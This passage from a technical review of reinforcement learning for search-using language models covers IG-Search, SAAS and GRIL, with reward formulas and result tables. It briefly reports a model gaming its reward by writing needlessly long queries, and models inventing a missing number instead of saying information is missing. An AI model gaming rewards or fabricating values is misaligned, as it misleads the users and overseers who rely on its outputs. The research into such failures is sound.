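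That rounding is one of several safeguards, and tests without them show how easily such a reward goes wrong:

- The system ignores any gain between −0.5 and 0.5. In one case, the model already knew that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. Its search returned a passage that also mentioned 1887, which made the model slightly less sure of 1889. The gain was −0.24, although the query was a good one.
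- It multiplies negative gains by 0.1. At full strength, they taught the model to avoid searching, and its average score fell to 39.1%, below the 40.3% it reached with no information-gain reward at all.
- It divides the reward by the length of the query. Without this step, the model wrote needlessly long queries to collect more reward, and scored 40.8%.

With all the safeguards, the new reward raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points, to 43.0%. The gain was larger on some questions that need several facts, such as those in HotpotQA, where the score rose from 40.2% to 43.6%. The reward also made the number of searches depend more on the question. The model averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on those that need several, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for AutoRefine, the method that IG-Search builds on. Each training step took about 6.4% longer.

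The reward also works when every rollout for a question fails, which happened on about 58% of questions at the first training step and 10% at step 200. One question asked who directed the winner of the Academy Award for Best Picture for 1994. The model's first search found a passage naming the director, Robert Zemeckis, but after a second search the model named the film's producer instead. The first query had an information gain of 1.58, but an outcome reward would have given it no credit.

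Like Toolformer's filter, this reward is higher for results that make a known text easier to predict. A lookup that corrects the model's answer from 1934 to 1931 therefore gets a large reward, while one that confirms a year the model already had right gets almost none. This suits a system that should check only doubtful claims, provided the model can tell in advance which ones are doubtful. The method needs a reference answer for every training question, and Liang and colleagues haven't tested it on long answers. A page about the Velmar Bridge could help with only one sentence of such an answer, so a single score for the whole text would be a poor measure of the search.

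### Charging for searches

An outcome reward leads to too many searches, much as it led to too many Python calls. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that almost every rollout included a search by the 50th training step, even on questions the model could answer without searching. When they added a fixed penalty for searches, the model also cut back on necessary ones. Its accuracy fell below that of the model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

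This seems at odds with the earlier result, in which a penalty for each call greatly reduced a model's use of Python with little loss of accuracy. In that experiment, the penalty came after the model had learned to use the tool. A model that still searches badly gains little from each search, so even a small penalty can outweigh the benefit and lead the model to stop searching, which leaves it no chance to improve.

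GRPO can make this worse. Suppose all four rollouts on a hard question are wrong, after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches. With a charge of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their small standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rollout that didn't search, even though its answer is wrong. The advantages would be the same if the charge were a hundred times smaller.

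SAAS makes the charge depend on what the model can do at that stage of training. For each question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it. The software then sorts the question into one of three classes:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the question doesn't need a search.
- If none of those is right but at least one attempt with search is, the question needs a search.
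- Otherwise, the need is unclear.

The reward is the answer's F1 score plus a search term that applies only when F1 is 1. With N searches in the rollout and α = 0.05, that term is

- −α × N if the question doesn't need a search
- −α × max(0, N − N_min) if it does
- 0 if the need is unclear

N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt with search. The table applies these rules to three questions, using invented counts. The rewards are for the four attempts with search.

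| Question | Right without search | Attempts with search | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Golden Gate Bridge open? | 3 of 4 | Right after 0, 1, 1 and 3 searches | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95, 0.85 |
| When did the Velmar Bridge open? | 0 of 4 | Right after 2, 3 and 5 searches, wrong after 1 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.85, 0 |
| Who designed the Velmar Bridge? | 1 of 4 | Right after 1, 2 and 4 searches, wrong after 2 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0 |

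On the second question, N_min is 2, so the penalty starts with the third search. The wrong attempt scores 0 however many searches it included, so the model can't raise its score by giving up sooner.

Exempting the first N_min searches from the penalty has less effect than it appears to. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, a flat penalty on every search would produce the same advantages whenever all the attempts with search are right. Even on the second question, a flat penalty would give rewards of 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and −0.05, and the advantages would hardly change. The larger difference from a flat penalty is that SAAS doesn't penalize searches in wrong attempts.

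SAAS also delays the search penalty, first training the model on F1 alone until its performance stops improving. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while its searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. Sorting the questions only once, before training, also lowered accuracy, to 42.8%. The model's abilities change during training; in an earlier run, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

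The fairest comparison is with the same models trained by GRPO on F1 alone. The figures are averages over the seven question sets that Search-R1 used, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Model | Accuracy, F1 alone → SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 |

SAAS cut searches by 43–67% and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Accuracy fell more on questions that need several facts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but didn't fall on TriviaQA. Some of the searches SAAS eliminated were therefore useful.

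The models still searched more than they needed to. On questions they could answer without searching, the models trained on F1 searched every time, and those trained with SAAS searched 46–61% of the time.

### Learning to stop when information is missing

Search agents learn to search because searching leads to right answers. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded models for stopping. They gave models maths problems with a necessary fact missing. The models often wrote something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and carried on with an invented number. This resembles the behaviour in the bridge example, except that here the doubt appears in the text.

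The GRIL method trains models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. To make an incomplete problem, the researchers removed a sentence containing a number and checked that this left the problem unsolvable. If the model writes "insufficient information" as its answer, the software supplies the missing sentence and the model tries again. If the model instead tries to solve the incomplete problem, it gets negative feedback. It has up to four turns in total.

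On an incomplete problem, the reward is

R = 0.3 × r_base × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × r_correct

where n is the number of turns before the model asks for the missing information. The second term applies only if the final answer is right. With r_base and r_correct both set to 1, a model that asks at once and then solves the problem earns 1.0. If it makes one false start first, it earns 0.85. On a complete problem, it earns r_correct for a right answer and loses 2 for asking unnecessarily, which stops it from asking every time.

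The table gives the percentage of incomplete grade-school problems that each model eventually solved.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt warns of missing information | Fine-tuned | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 72.8 |

GRIL gave the best results with all four models, but a warning in the prompt produced most of the improvement in three of them. Those three could already detect that something was missing and mainly had to be prompted to act on it. This fits the evidence that models can detect a need for a tool without calling one.

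The training taught models to ask selectively. On an even mix of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 86% of the incomplete ones, up from 42%, and about 96% of its requests were justified. It also improved on ordinary complete problems, from 52.0% to 69.7%. The share of a response that came after the first sign of doubt fell from 63% to 27% on one outside set of problems with missing premises, but only from 43% to 40% on another.

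Qiu and colleagues also removed premises from HotpotQA and from a set of common-sense questions, and the trained models did better on those too. But a missing premise is different from a missing fact. A careful reader can see from the wording that a maths problem lacks a number, whereas "When did the Velmar Bridge open?" is a complete question, and whether the model needs help with it depends only on what the model knows.

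GRIL's pauses come between turns. The model ends its response with a request for information and starts a new response when the information arrives, so it never resumes a half-finished answer. The reward counts turns, not tokens, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to stop partway through a response, although most of the trained models did write less. The information comes from a simulated user who always has the right sentence, whereas a search engine often fails to return it.

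### Where the learned lookups occur

In Search-R1, all the lookups come in the reasoning trace, before a short answer. The original loop allows a query inside the answer, but the prompt specifies a bare answer, so the model has little incentive to write one. The format reward in the follow-up discourages it. The format checker accepts a query only after a finished piece of reasoning and rejects any search marker inside the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter models, a right answer with a format error earned 0.6 instead of 1, so a model that stopped in the middle of its visible answer to check a date would lose 40% of its reward, even if the check made the answer right.

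More recent systems keep this structure. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), the model can either search or finish by answering at each turn. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains models for long web research tasks, where each action either calls a tool or gives the final answer.

Long answers are a better test of how far the behaviour transfers. In the follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained models on ASQA and also tested them on ELI5. The reward was again word overlap with a reference answer, plus the format reward. These are the F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for the version that could search:

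| Method | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 30.3 | 20.1 |
| Untrained, one search at the start | 31.7 | 20.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 50.4 | 27.5 |

Search added 6.7 points on ASQA and nothing on ELI5. The pattern was the same for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. The models hadn't trained on ELI5, so the learned searching may not have carried over to a new kind of question. But FLARE didn't help significantly on ELI5 either, and word overlap is a crude measure of an open-ended explanation, since changing 1934 to 1931 in a 200-word answer would barely affect the score.

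Even here, the model finished searching before it began its answer. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long research answers, also gives them separate formats for tool calls and the answer. A user would wait for the research to finish and then read an answer written without further checks.

Some parts of the skill transfer. Search-R1's models improved on sets of questions they hadn't trained on, and they could switch to a different search engine. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, a model trained with a keyword search engine scored 28.0% with that engine and 49.6% with Google. Writing a good query and reading the results should be much the same in the middle of an answer. Deciding to interrupt the answer is different, because these models learned to search while working on a question and weren't trained to recognize when a sentence they had already written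 for the user might be wrong.

To learn that, a model would need rollouts in which it searches between passages and a reward that depends on individual claims. Rewards for long texts often measure broader qualities. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts, and its reward for writing quality covers fluency, coherence and helpfulness but not fine-grained factual accuracy. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used as rewards score each claim in a long answer, but the model they trained had no search tool.
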